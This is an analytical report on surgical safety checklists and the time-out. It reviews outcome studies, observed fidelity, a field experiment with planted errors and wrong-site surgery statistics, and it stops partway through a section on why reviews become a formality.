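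Putting deliberate errors in permits would measure the catch rate more directly. A plant could choose a line that is already empty and isolated on every side, put the wrong valve number on the permit, and see whether the issuer or the holder notices during the site visit. A supervisor who knows about the test would stand at the pipe and stop the job before anyone touched a bolt. Thirty such tests a year would give only a rough figure. If reviewers caught 24, or 80%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to about 90%. The plant would also have to tell staff in advance that such tests happen, and some would then check more carefully than usual, so the measured rate would probably be too high.

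## What happens in a surgical time-out, and do patients fare better for it?

Unlike permits to work, surgical checklists have outcome studies. Several suggest that patients have fewer complications after a hospital adopts the WHO checklist, but one of the largest found almost no change, and the evidence on deaths is weaker. All of these studies test the checklist's three pauses together, so they can't isolate the effect of the time-out, which is the second pause.

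### The three pauses

The checklist has 19 items. The sign-in comes before anesthesia, and WHO requires at least a nurse and the anesthesiologist to be present. The patient confirms their name, the operation, its site and their consent. The coordinator checks that the surgeon has marked the site, then asks the anesthesiologist about the anesthesia machine and drugs, the oxygen sensor, allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.

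The time-out comes next, just before the incision, and involves the whole team. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms the name of the operation, the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, and the specimen labels. The team then discusses the patient's recovery. The surgery is nearly over by then, so the sign-out is not a review before work starts.

The team uses some time-out items to verify a fact, while others are meant to start a discussion. WHO does not make this distinction, so the last two columns below are our own interpretation.

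| Item | Who answers | Kind | What could contradict the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names and roles of everyone present | Each person | Conversation | Nothing |
| Patient's name, procedure, place of incision | Surgeon, anesthesiologist and circulating nurse, individually | Fact | Consent form, identity band, mark on the skin |
| Antibiotics within the last 60 minutes | Usually the anesthesiologist | Fact | Drug record |
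| Critical steps, duration, expected blood loss | Surgeon | Conversation | Nothing |
| Concerns about this patient | Anesthesiologist | Conversation | Nothing |
| Sterile instruments | Scrub nurse or technologist | Fact | Sterility indicator |
| Equipment problems and other concerns | Nursing team | Conversation | Little, unless someone tests the equipment |
| Essential images on display | Surgeon and coordinator | Fact | The screen |

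Someone can check a fact item, such as the surgical site, by looking at the mark on the patient, and may discover that the team is wrong. Researchers can therefore measure how often the item catches errors. A conversation item, such as the surgeon's estimate of blood loss, has no record to check it against, so its value lies in what colleagues do after hearing it.

A fact item fails when people answer without looking, as the Fresno team did, and a conversation item fails when someone who has a worry doesn't mention it. WHO allows the anesthesiologist to say only that there is no special concern. That is sensible for a routine case, but listeners can't tell whether the anesthesiologist thought about it.

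The wording of a question matters too. WHO's guidelines for safe surgery (2009) suggest that the nurse name the patient, the operation and the side, then ask whether everyone agrees. People can say yes without looking at anything. Asking "Which side?" would make somebody give the answer, although the surgeon might still give it from faulty memory.

A time-out can also correct a plan without stopping it. If nobody has given the antibiotics, WHO wants the team to give them before the incision, and if the dose is more than an hour old, the team should consider another. This counts as a catch under the definition used here, even though the operation goes ahead. The check is weaker for images, because the surgeon decides whether to proceed if necessary ones are missing. The person whose work is under review can therefore waive the check.

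### How it fits with the Universal Protocol

Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, an American body that sets standards for health care, also have to follow its rules on wrong-site surgery. These rules go back to the Universal Protocol for Preventing Wrong Site, Wrong Procedure, and Wrong Person Surgery (Joint Commission, *National Patient Safety Goals*, 2024). Its three parts are verification before the procedure, marking of the site, and the time-out. A new chapter of goals replaced the old one in January 2026. According to OR Manager (2025), it added no requirements.

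The time-out in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) is narrower than WHO's. The team must agree on at least the patient's identity, the site and the procedure, but need not discuss blood loss or equipment. A designated person starts the time-out, and everyone involved in the procedure from the beginning takes part. If a different person performs a second procedure on the same patient, the team holds another time-out first. The hospital must document that the time-out took place, but decides how much to record.

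The Joint Commission asks for more than WHO does in the steps before the time-out. The hospital must use a standard list to verify that documents, test results, and any blood or implants are available. The practitioner who is accountable for the procedure and will be present for it normally marks the site. The mark must still be visible after staff disinfect and drape the skin, and a sticker alone is not enough.

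Neither set of rules plainly tells the team to look at the mark during the time-out. WHO has the coordinator check it at sign-in, before draping, while the Joint Commission requires the team at least to agree on the site. A team can therefore agree on the wrong knee without seeing the mark. Hospitals may add a check of the mark to the time-out, and the Fresno case suggests to us that they should.

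Hospitals can combine the two sources. In its time-out guidance, the Minnesota Hospital Association credits the WHO checklist for the item on introductions and recommends suspending other activity as far as possible. Some clinicians objected to introducing themselves before every case when they already knew each other, so the association suggests doing it before the first case and passing the information on when somebody takes over.

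### Eight hospitals, before and after

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), the study that made the checklist famous, compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced it, with no control group. The hospitals were in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and they introduced the checklist over one week to one month. The study followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. In-hospital complications within 30 days of surgery fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

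Something else could have changed at the same time and caused the improvement. Haynes and colleagues argue that surgery does not improve by itself as fast as it did in their study, which lasted less than a year. They also considered whether staff took more care because they were being watched. Data collectors observed 37.5% of the operations directly, and adjusting for their presence did not change the result. But staff could have known about the project even when no observer was in the room, so the adjustment only partly addresses this concern.

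Other changes also accompanied the list. Researchers told each local leader where the hospital's care fell short, visited every site and supplied a training video. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were frequent.

Results at individual hospitals suggest that the checklist may work in more than one way. At one hospital in a lower-income country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The better use of antibiotics plausibly explains the drop in infections.

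At one high-income hospital, staff completed all six of the study's tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, and they had always confirmed the patient's identity and surgical site aloud. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. None of the eight hospitals had previously held formal team briefings, so the checklist items that prompt the team to talk may have made the difference. However, the researchers could not measure how well teams carried out those items, and results from one hospital picked out after the fact could easily mislead.

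### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had started using one. They then compared a three-month period ending three months before that date with another starting three months after it. The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones.

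| Outcome, adjusted for patient mix | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks when events are rare. Neither change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show there was no effect. The interval for deaths is consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported. By the rule of thumb used earlier for permits, a study would need about 300,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, almost three times the size of Ontario's groups.

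The evidence against a large effect on complications is stronger, since the confidence interval extends only to a fall of about 10%. Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more, but about five would show a significant change by chance alone. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, while deep blood clots rose from 0.03% to 0.07%. We doubt that the checklist caused the rise in clots. With so many outcomes under study, some will change by chance or because staff record them differently.

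### Norway's stepped-wedge trial

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial at a 1,100-bed teaching hospital and a 300-bed community hospital. Randomising individual patients would have been difficult, because a team that used the checklist in the morning would remember it in the afternoon. The researchers used a stepped-wedge design instead, randomising the order in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist, three or four weeks apart, until all of them had it.

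| Specialty | First three months | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthopedic | Usual care | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Cardiothoracic | Usual care | Usual care | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Neurosurgery | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| General | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Checklist | Checklist |
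| Urologic | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Checklist |

Each specialty acts as its own control, and at most steps some specialties have the checklist while others don't. If complications fall everywhere in March, for instance because the hospital hires more nurses, they will also fall in the specialties still under usual care. A simple before-and-after study can't separate the effect of such a change from the effect of the checklist.

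Because orthopedics started first under this design, it contributed more operations to the checklist stage than to the control stage. This can make the checklist appear to reduce complications even if it has no effect. Suppose the checklist is useless, heart surgeons have complications in 40% of operations and orthopedic surgeons in 8%, and each group does 100 operations a month. If orthopedics switches to the checklist after three of ten months and heart surgery after seven, the overall complication rate would be 30% under usual care and 18% with the checklist.

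The mix of cases did differ between the control and checklist stages. Orthopedic surgery rose from 32.7% to 55.3% of operations, and the share of patients given regional instead of general anesthesia rose from 31.8% to 45.3%. Emergencies also rose from 41.0% to 45.8%, which should have made outcomes worse. But the share of cardiothoracic surgery, by far the riskiest specialty, hardly changed (13.4% and 12.5%). After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, other illnesses, urgency and type of anesthesia, the odds of a complication without the checklist were still 1.95 times those with it, almost the same as before adjustment (1.91).

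This adjustment does not seem to have covered the share of patients who had more than one procedure, which was 19.6% in the control stage and 10.2% in the checklist stage. Patients who need a second operation are often in worse condition, so this difference may have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

The trial's best-known result is a fall in complications from 19.9% to 11.5%. The second figure covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist, or 73.4% of the 3,083 operations after its introduction. For all 3,083, the rate was 12.4%, which is the fairer figure because teams may skip the checklist when a patient is in danger. The other 820, with a partial checklist or none, must have had a rate of about 15%, still well below 19.9%. Partial use may help, or complications may have been falling for other reasons too. When Haugen and colleagues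 allowed for changes over time within each specialty, the odds ratio was 1.84, with a wide interval (1.27 to 2.65).

The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not a statistically significant change. Almost all of the change came from the smaller hospital, where the rate dropped from 1.9% to 0.2%, while the larger one went from 1.4% to 1.3%. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around death rates of 8% and 6%, several times what they found. To detect a fall from 1.6% to 1.0% reliably, they would have needed about 5,700 patients in each group.

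The trial also randomised only five specialties, too few for chance to balance the groups well. Haugen and colleagues did not account for similarities between patients within a specialty when they calculated the sample size. The published confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Complications fell significantly in every specialty except general surgery.

### Why might Ontario and Norway differ?

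Critics mostly blamed the way Ontario had adopted the checklist. Urbach and colleagues noted that few considered whether the checklist itself might be ineffective. Some of the proposed explanations can be tested against the published data.

The weakest explanation, it seems to us, is that the Ontario study looked for an effect too soon. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, thought an effect was unlikely to appear within three months even with full adoption, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. If he is right, benefits should be hard to find early on and grow with time. But Haynes and colleagues began counting in the first week of use, and the whole Norwegian trial took ten months. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

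Leape also objected to the mandate because "regulation works best when a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm". If compulsion was the problem, hospitals that started early and willingly should have done better than those that started close to the deadline. Urbach and colleagues compared hospitals that began before, around and after April 2010, when 37 of them started, and found no real difference. But the start date is only a rough sign of enthusiasm.

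If poor training explains the weak results, hospitals that trained their staff well should have seen larger gains. The Ontario data can't test this because 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special intervention or educational program, which could mean a month of coaching or an email. The Norwegian hospitals used standard lectures and information materials, which doesn't sound much more intensive than Ontario's training and falls short of a full training programme for surgical teams.

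Teams may have recorded checklists that they did not really carry out. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%, compared with 73.4% in Norway. Ontario's figures date from the first half of 2013, about three years after most hospitals started using the checklist, so they don't describe the study periods. Norway's figure is also self-reported, since the nurses who ran the checklist recorded its use.

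If the Ontario hospitals did a proper checklist only some of the time, the effect should shrink in proportion. If a proper checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, and a nominal one does nothing, Ontario's fall of about 8% would mean that fewer than one operation in five had a proper checklist. Even a 20% fall, at the edge of the confidence interval, would mean that only about 43% did. The next section looks at what observers in operating rooms found about how often checklists were done properly.

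Low starting rates don't explain much of why Ontario improved so little. PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a summary on an American patient-safety website, points out that Ontario's rates before the checklist were comparable to those that earlier studies had reached after it, and suggests that checklists may stop working below some threshold. But 61% of Ontario's operations were on patients who did not stay in hospital, which lowers the average. Among inpatients, 1.71% died before the checklist, a higher rate than in the eight hospitals or in Norway, and 1.58% died after it. For emergency operations, the rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. The proportional fall was between 7% and 9% in both groups, as it was overall.

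Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues argued instead, in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), that the early studies had exaggerated the benefit. Hospital accreditors had long required site marking and identity checks, and oxygen monitoring had been standard in North America for decades, so the checklist added little. Earlier research had also suggested that perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Teams also tend to skip the checklist for the patients at highest risk, so a study that counts only completed checklists will overstate the benefit.

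That last objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team used the checklist. The objection does apply to Norway's 11.5%, but not to its 12.4%. Urbach and colleagues called for randomised designs, including the stepped wedge, and in the Norwegian trial that followed, complications fell about as much as they had in the eight hospitals. Urbach and colleagues' argument about deaths has held up better.

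We don't think any one explanation reconciles the two results. The Ontario study relied on administrative records, so it could have missed many complications, but a 40% fall among those it did record would still have been obvious. Our best guess is that some Ontario hospitals barely changed what their teams did, and that the Norwegian estimate is too high. A hospital that adopts the checklist to satisfy a regulator would probably get a result closer to Ontario's.

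### What larger collections of studies add

de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies and declined to average them because most were weak. Only four had a control group running at the same time. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. One of the four was a randomised trial of 700 patients in India, where deaths were 10% without the checklist and 5.7% with it, although the overall complication rate did not change significantly.

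The review also found no significant fall in deaths in any study from a developed country, while 75% of the studies from developing countries found one. We think this overstates the contrast. The reviewers list a significant fall in deaths for Jordan, but Haynes and colleagues reported that fall for "site 1" and say that sites 1 to 4 were in high-income countries. The reviewers seem to have matched the site numbers to the order of hospitals in a separate list. It is still plausible that hospitals with more to improve gain more, since deaths at the high-income sites combined fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not significant.

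*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2018) compared 44,814 patients who had planned inpatient surgery at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. Surgical teams used a checklist for 89.8% of them. These patients' odds of dying were about half those of the others (odds ratio 0.49), but complications were about as common (1.02). A checklist that works by preventing infections and bleeding should reduce complications too. It seems more likely that the hospitals using checklists were better at rescuing patients once something had gone wrong, although a checklist could also help with this by making sure the team has blood ready. According to the paper, the difference may simply reflect better care in hospitals where checklists are routine.

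The same paper pooled 11 studies with 453,292 patients and found lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.75) and complications (0.73). Results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain, so these averages are a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

Reviews also tend to mix different checklists. *Safety of surgery*, which graded the quality of meta-analyses after a search in May 2023, excluded four of the eight publications it reviewed in full because they covered checklists other than WHO's. In the end it graded three.

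### How much of this is the time-out?

These studies can't show whether the time-out itself improves patients' outcomes. Hospitals introduced the checklist's three pauses together, and none of the studies compared the full checklist with one that left out the time-out. Some teams in the Norwegian trial completed only part of the checklist, but the results don't separate them by which part they skipped. Many hospitals also confirmed the patient and the site aloud before they adopted the checklist, so the studies often compare an old time-out with a longer one.

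The closest thing to a test of a single checklist item concerns antibiotics. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) re-examined 3,702 procedures from one of the Norwegian hospitals. Where teams used all three parts of the checklist, the share of patients who had antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the use of warming blankets from 35.3% to 42.4%. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

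The improvement in antibiotic use is too small to explain that fall. Even if antibiotics before the incision prevented every infection, raising their use by that amount would have cut the rate only from 7.4% to about 6.0%. Warming, better teamwork or differences between the patients must account for the rest. The 2019 paper concludes that good implementation improved care, which led to better outcomes. The first claim has direct support, but the second is less certain because the comparison singles out operations with a complete checklist, which may have been easier.

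The outcome studies provide the least evidence on the time-out's original purpose, preventing wrong-site surgery. The studies from the eight hospitals, Ontario and Norway don't list it separately among their complications, which are mostly problems such as infections, bleeding and heart attacks. Two of the studies reviewed by de Jager and colleagues did count wrong-side operations, but found very few. In an Indian study of 152 patients, the rate fell from 1.38% to zero, but the first figure probably represents a single case. Among 12,390 neurosurgical cases in Germany, it fell from 0.03% to zero, which was not statistically significant. Wrong-site surgery is so rare that a time-out could prevent every case without visibly changing a complication rate of 4% or 20%.

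## How faithfully is the time-out carried out, and does it catch errors?

Surgical teams nearly always hold the time-out, but at least some skip items that their records show as done. In the only experiment we know of that directly tested whether teams catch errors, they challenged about half of the errors surgeons had planted. The most detailed evidence on both points comes from single hospitals, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere.

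### Forty-two seconds in Copenhagen

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison of records with practice. It covers 45 gynecological operations, all but one planned, in a single operating room at Copenhagen University Hospital between August and October 2021. A system called the OR Black Box recorded video, sound and equipment data in the room. Three researchers watched the recordings and compared them with the boxes the circulating nurse had ticked in each patient's electronic record.

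The hospital had adapted the WHO checklist into 28 items, eight of them in the time-out. The researchers scored three things:

- Compliance is whether the team held the pause at the right time. For the time-out, this meant between the start of anesthesia and the incision.
- Quality is the share of items that at least one person said aloud during that period.
- Engagement is the share of people in the room who had stopped what they were doing. Anyone who was opening instruments, pulling on gloves, using a phone or chatting did not count.

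In this report, quality and engagement are both measures of fidelity. The study's "compliance" score differs from recorded compliance because the researchers observed whether the pause took place.

The time-out took place in all 45 operations. Its median length was 0.7 minutes, with a range of 0.2 to 3.3 minutes. On average, 77% of the people present had stopped other work. The records showed 95% of the time-out items as done, but the researchers heard only 47%.

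| Time-out item | Spoken on video (of 45) | Ticked in the record (of 45) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's identity | 45 | 45 |
| Procedure | 45 | 45 |
| Surgical site | 34 | 45 |
| Critical events the surgeon expects | 31 | 41 |
| Critical events the anesthesia team expects | 10 | 40 |
| Introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Patient's position | 0 | 43 |
| Sterile field | 0 | 40 |

The third row shows the gap that matters most for wrong-site surgery. In 11 operations the nurse recorded the site as verified although nobody had mentioned it. This may be less alarming in gynecology than in knee surgery, because "removal of the uterus" identifies the site. But "removal of an ovary" leaves out which side, and the published figures don't separate the two kinds of operation.

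The scoring was also strict. During the sign-in, for example, staff checked the anesthesia machine and the oxygen sensor but did not confirm the checks aloud, so Møller and colleagues counted those items as not done. Teams that discussed the patient's position usually did so before anesthesia, too early to count towards the time-out. If we leave out position and the sterile field, which nobody mentioned during a time-out, teams said 62% of the remaining items aloud and ticked 96%. The strict scoring therefore explains part of the gap, but far from all of it.

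Saying a check aloud matters more for some items than for others. A nurse who silently confirms that the instruments are sterile still protects the patient, but a surgeon who silently confirms the left side doesn't give colleagues a chance to object if that is the wrong side.

The study also covers only one room, one specialty and daytime work. The staff had agreed to be recorded and may have behaved better because of it, though the system had been running for nearly a year by then. If so, ordinary time-outs at this hospital are less complete than the recorded ones. Two or three researchers rated most of the operations, but one rated the last ten alone. The recordings also can't show whether a skipped item would have revealed a problem.

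### Why other hospitals look better

In *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022), 12 hospitals reported applying the time-out in 94% of 8,622 operations. But a time-out counted as applied if the team had completed at least one item. By that rule, all 45 Copenhagen time-outs would count, but none would if the team had to speak every item, because the best Copenhagen team spoke six of the eight.

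Some of the Swiss hospitals asked for a "partially applied" category, and with it, 85% of time-outs were complete. That figure is also unreliable, because two hospitals did not use the category and some others applied it when only a signature was missing. The checklists ranged from 18 to 50 items, so a complete one meant different things in different hospitals. Fridrich and colleagues warn that looking only at high compliance rates can create a false sense of safety.

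But self-reporting can't be the whole explanation, because observers at one Swiss hospital also saw very good time-outs. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019), two trained observers watched 72 time-outs at the University Hospital of Basel in 2017. Teams completed each item on the list in at least 96% of cases. They introduced themselves in 71 of the 72, compared with 3 of 45 in Copenhagen.

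One possible reason is that the Basel teams could see the observers, and in 21% of all observed situations a team member remarked on their presence. Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, saw a strong effect of this kind when they spent 60 hours over two weeks in the operating rooms of a university hospital in sub-Saharan Africa. Staff used the checklist in few operations at first and in all of them by the last two days. The forms did not become more complete over the same period, which suggests to us that an observer can get people to start using the checklist more easily than to work through it properly.

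Basel's own results also suggest that the observer effect is not the full explanation. The same observers watched 32 sign-outs, and teams carried out only 7 correctly. The rest fell short mostly because the surgeon, a nurse or the anesthesiologist had already left or was busy elsewhere.

The other possible reason is how teams used the list. In Basel they read it aloud in full in 87% of the observations, and the anesthesiologist, surgeon and nurse each had their own items. In Copenhagen the list appeared only on the computer screen, and a gynecologist talked the team through it in 43 of 45 operations. Someone speaking from memory will probably remember the patient's name and the operation but forget the introductions, which is roughly what the Copenhagen table shows. Neither study tested this explanation.

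Aveling and colleagues also observed two British university hospitals, for 52 hours in total. Staff used the checklist in every operation and filled in all the paperwork, and internal audits put its use above 90%. But staff often carried on preparing during the time-out, and some were distracted or absent.

Some of the records at the African hospital could not have been true. The hospital had no surgical markers, yet the box for a marked site was always ticked yes. The teams never introduced themselves, but the nurse always ticked that they had. In one operation, the nurse recorded that the specimen was correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

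### Errors planted in Mainz

Even a complete time-out may not catch an error. Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues (2020) tested this by deliberately introducing errors in the children's surgery department of the university hospital in Mainz, Germany (*The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*, *BMJ Quality & Safety*).

Two senior surgeons took part. Random lists determined which 120 of 1,800 operations over 16 months would include a deliberate error in the time-out, and what type of error it would be. In this department the surgeon opens the time-out by going through the patient's details with the consent form in hand. In the selected cases the surgeon got one detail wrong, for example by saying left instead of right, or that a child with an allergy had none. An observer, usually a senior medical student, noted whether anyone objected before the physicians had finished their part of the time-out.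 The ethics board required the error to be corrected before the operation, so if nobody objected, the surgeon pretended to have just remembered the correct detail.

The parents had consented, but the surgical teams did not know about the study. Outside the research group, only the chief of anesthesia and the director of operative services knew.

Teams caught 65 of the 120 errors, or 54% (95% confidence interval 45% to 63%). The researchers had expected them to catch about 95%.

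| Planted error | Planted | Noticed | Share noticed (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 30 | 23 | 77% (58 to 90) |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% (38 to 88) |
| Site or side | 15 | 9 | 60% (32 to 84) |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% (23 to 77) |
| Operation | 16 | 7 | 44% (20 to 70) |
| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% (15 to 49) |

"Noticed" here means that somebody spoke up. Wrong ages, many of them probably harmless, pull the average down. Without them, teams noticed 62% of errors. They noticed 26 of 46 errors (57%) in the patient's name, the procedure or the site. The gap between gender and age is wide enough to rank those two, but the groups are too small to rank most types of error against each other.

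The team went through every element of the time-out in all 120 cases, but the catch rate was 54%. It should be lower where teams also skip items. For example, if a team mentions the site in 76% of time-outs, as in Copenhagen, and notices a wrong site 60% of the time when somebody mentions it, the time-out would catch about 45% of wrong sites. These percentages come from two very different hospitals, so the calculation only illustrates how skipping items and failing to notice errors together lower the catch rate.

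Of the errors that were caught, anesthesiologists spotted 64%, nurses 28%, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students 1%. Anesthesiologists caught about 35% of all 120 errors. Muensterer and colleagues suggest that anesthesiologists catch more because they need the patient's age, weight and allergies for their own work, have a speaking part in the time-out, and don't depend on the surgeon in the way that a trainee does. We can't tell how much worse the teams would have done without anesthesiologists, because a nurse might have caught the same error a second later.

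The true catch rate at this hospital could be higher than 54%. The nurses' part of the time-out and the surgeon's final question about whether everyone agreed both came after the cut-off. Some people may also have noticed the error but taken it for a slip of the tongue, and the researchers did not ask them afterwards. On the other hand, the two surgeons running the experiment led unusually complete time-outs, and their staff may have become more alert after hearing them correct themselves so often.

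Planted wrong-side errors are also probably easier to catch than real ones, though nobody has measured this. In Mainz, only the surgeon's words were wrong. The consent form and the mark on the skin were right, so anyone who compared them with what the surgeon said could find the conflict. But in the Fresno knee operation, the drapes and the latest form both indicated the wrong leg.

Muensterer and colleagues describe their study as the first field experiment of this kind. We know of no repeat in another hospital or in adult surgery. A repeat would be worthwhile because the method needs few resources and a second study would help show whether the Mainz result is typical.

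### How many wrong-site operations could a time-out prevent?

How much harm time-outs prevent depends on how many cases go through one before the harm happens, and on how often the time-out catches an error that reaches it. Reviewers of past cases can judge the first fairly well, but they may assume that the time-out catches every such error.

*Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a "knife check", in which at least two members of staff question and answer each other aloud immediately before the surgeon receives the scalpel. Its designers introduced it after six wrong-side errors came to light in 2006, and they say it would have caught every error they knew of. That is their judgement of a check they designed in response to those errors, and it depends on somebody noticing the mistake and saying so, which happened about half the time in Mainz.

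English data give a better idea of which cases a time-out could reach. NHS England (2026) counted 403 Never Events between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 166 were wrong-site surgery. Never Events are a fixed list of serious incidents that hospitals should be able to prevent. The figures are provisional and may change after local investigations. The grouping below is ours.

| Type of wrong-site case | Cases | Could a pause before the first cut catch it? |
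| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure or incision at the wrong side or site (46), procedure meant for another patient (17), wrong procedure (4) | 67 | Yes, in principle |
| Nerve block (38) or injection (30) at the wrong site | 68 | Only if the person with the needle holds a separate pause |
| Wrong skin lesion (22), procedure outside the surgical plan (8), removal of an organ that should have stayed (1) | 31 | Sometimes; the mark may be on the wrong lesion, or the mistake may happen during the operation |

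Nerve blocks, which numb part of the body, are usually given before the surgical time-out, so the time-out comes too late to prevent a block on the wrong side. The Joint Commission requires a separate time-out when a different person performs a second procedure, and this rule would help if hospitals applied it to blocks.

That leaves 67 cases, or 40%, that an ordinary time-out clearly addresses. Suppose a complete time-out catches 57% of errors in patient, procedure or site, as in Mainz. If none of the 67 teams had held a time-out, complete ones would have stopped about 38 cases. If all 67 had already held a complete one, requiring it would have prevented none, because the errors had got past it. NHS England's totals don't show how many of the teams held a time-out.

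American reports do mention time-outs. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists 127 wrong surgeries, of which 86 were at the wrong site, including 48 on the wrong side. A third of the wrong-side cases were nerve blocks or injections for pain, which fits the English pattern. "Time-out was not performed or was incomplete" makes up 10% of the contributing factors, which does not mean it contributed to 10% of the surgeries.

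The 10% is a share of the 1,520 contributing factors that reviewers identified, not of the 127 cases. It amounts to about 152 factors, more than the number of cases, so reviewers must have counted the time-out more than once in some cases. The time-out could have been a factor in most of the cases or in far fewer.

Even the true share would have to be compared with the share in uneventful operations, because the Copenhagen teams skipped items in every time-out. Permit investigations lack the same kind of comparison.

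### Why the counts are not rates

The published counts of wrong-site operations don't include the total number of operations, so they can't give a rate on their own. They probably also understate how many wrong-site operations occur.

In the English data, Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust had the most Never Events of any provider, with 12, while East Cheshire had one. Manchester's hospitals treat far more patients, so its rate per patient could be higher or lower than East Cheshire's.

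Hospitals also don't report every case. In the neurosurgery example, the official incident system had picked up only two of the six errors. Scans after the operation revealed three more, and a repeat operation revealed another. Some of the errors involved cuts in the middle of the back, through which a surgeon can reach either side, so the scar doesn't reveal the mistake, and there may have been other errors that nobody found.

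The Joint Commission relies mostly on voluntary reports, which cover only a small proportion of events, according to its *Sentinel Event Data Summary*. Its reports for 2024 include 246 wrong surgeries and objects left inside patients nationwide. In Texas, which has about one in eleven Americans, the Dallas Morning News found at least 200 reported "never events" a year in hospitals, according to Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered from potentially deadly surgical* (2026), and the true number is probably higher. This suggests how few events reach the Joint Commission, though the comparison is rough because the Texas figure may cover other kinds of event too.

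When reporting is incomplete, the number of reported errors can rise while the number of actual errors falls, or the reverse. If a hospital has ten wrong-side cases one year and reports three, then has six the next year and reports five, the reported count rises even though the hospital had fewer cases.

The American count rose 35%, from 94 wrong surgeries in 2020 to 127 in 2024. But reports of all other events except falls rose 24% over the same period, so part of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to report. Hospitals also postponed many operations in 2020 because of covid-19. The Joint Commission warns against using its data to draw conclusions about how common these events are or whether they are increasing.

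Comparing countries is harder still, because the Joint Commission counts wrong implants as wrong surgeries, while NHS England lists its 50 wrong implants separately. The definitions are also changing. In January 2026 the Joint Commission aligned its list of events with that of another American body, the National Quality Forum (Jacobs, 2026, *New Sentinel Event Reporting System Advances Surgical Learning, Practice Improvement*). NHS England is exploring a replacement for its own framework. The figures may therefore rise or fall over the next few years even if surgeons make as many mistakes as before.

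## Why do reviews turn into a formality, and what restores them?

Six causes come up repeatedly in IT, process plants and surgery: faults are rare, reviewers get little time for each plan, several people sign, the approver is far from the work, managers count completed forms, and past success makes the next job look safe. Laboratory experiments give good evidence for the effect of rare faults. For several of the other causes, the best evidence is a field study of safety cards on an Australian construction project. The evidence for the effect of past success comes mainly from accidents.

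### Faults are rare, so reviewers stop expecting them

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. When half the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were much quicker to decide that a display contained none.

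Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group found it again in 2007 with X-ray images of luggage. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) also reported it in trained security officers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade news report, describes a test in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session.

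| Search | Missed when targets were rare | Missed when half the images had a target |
| --- | --- | --- |
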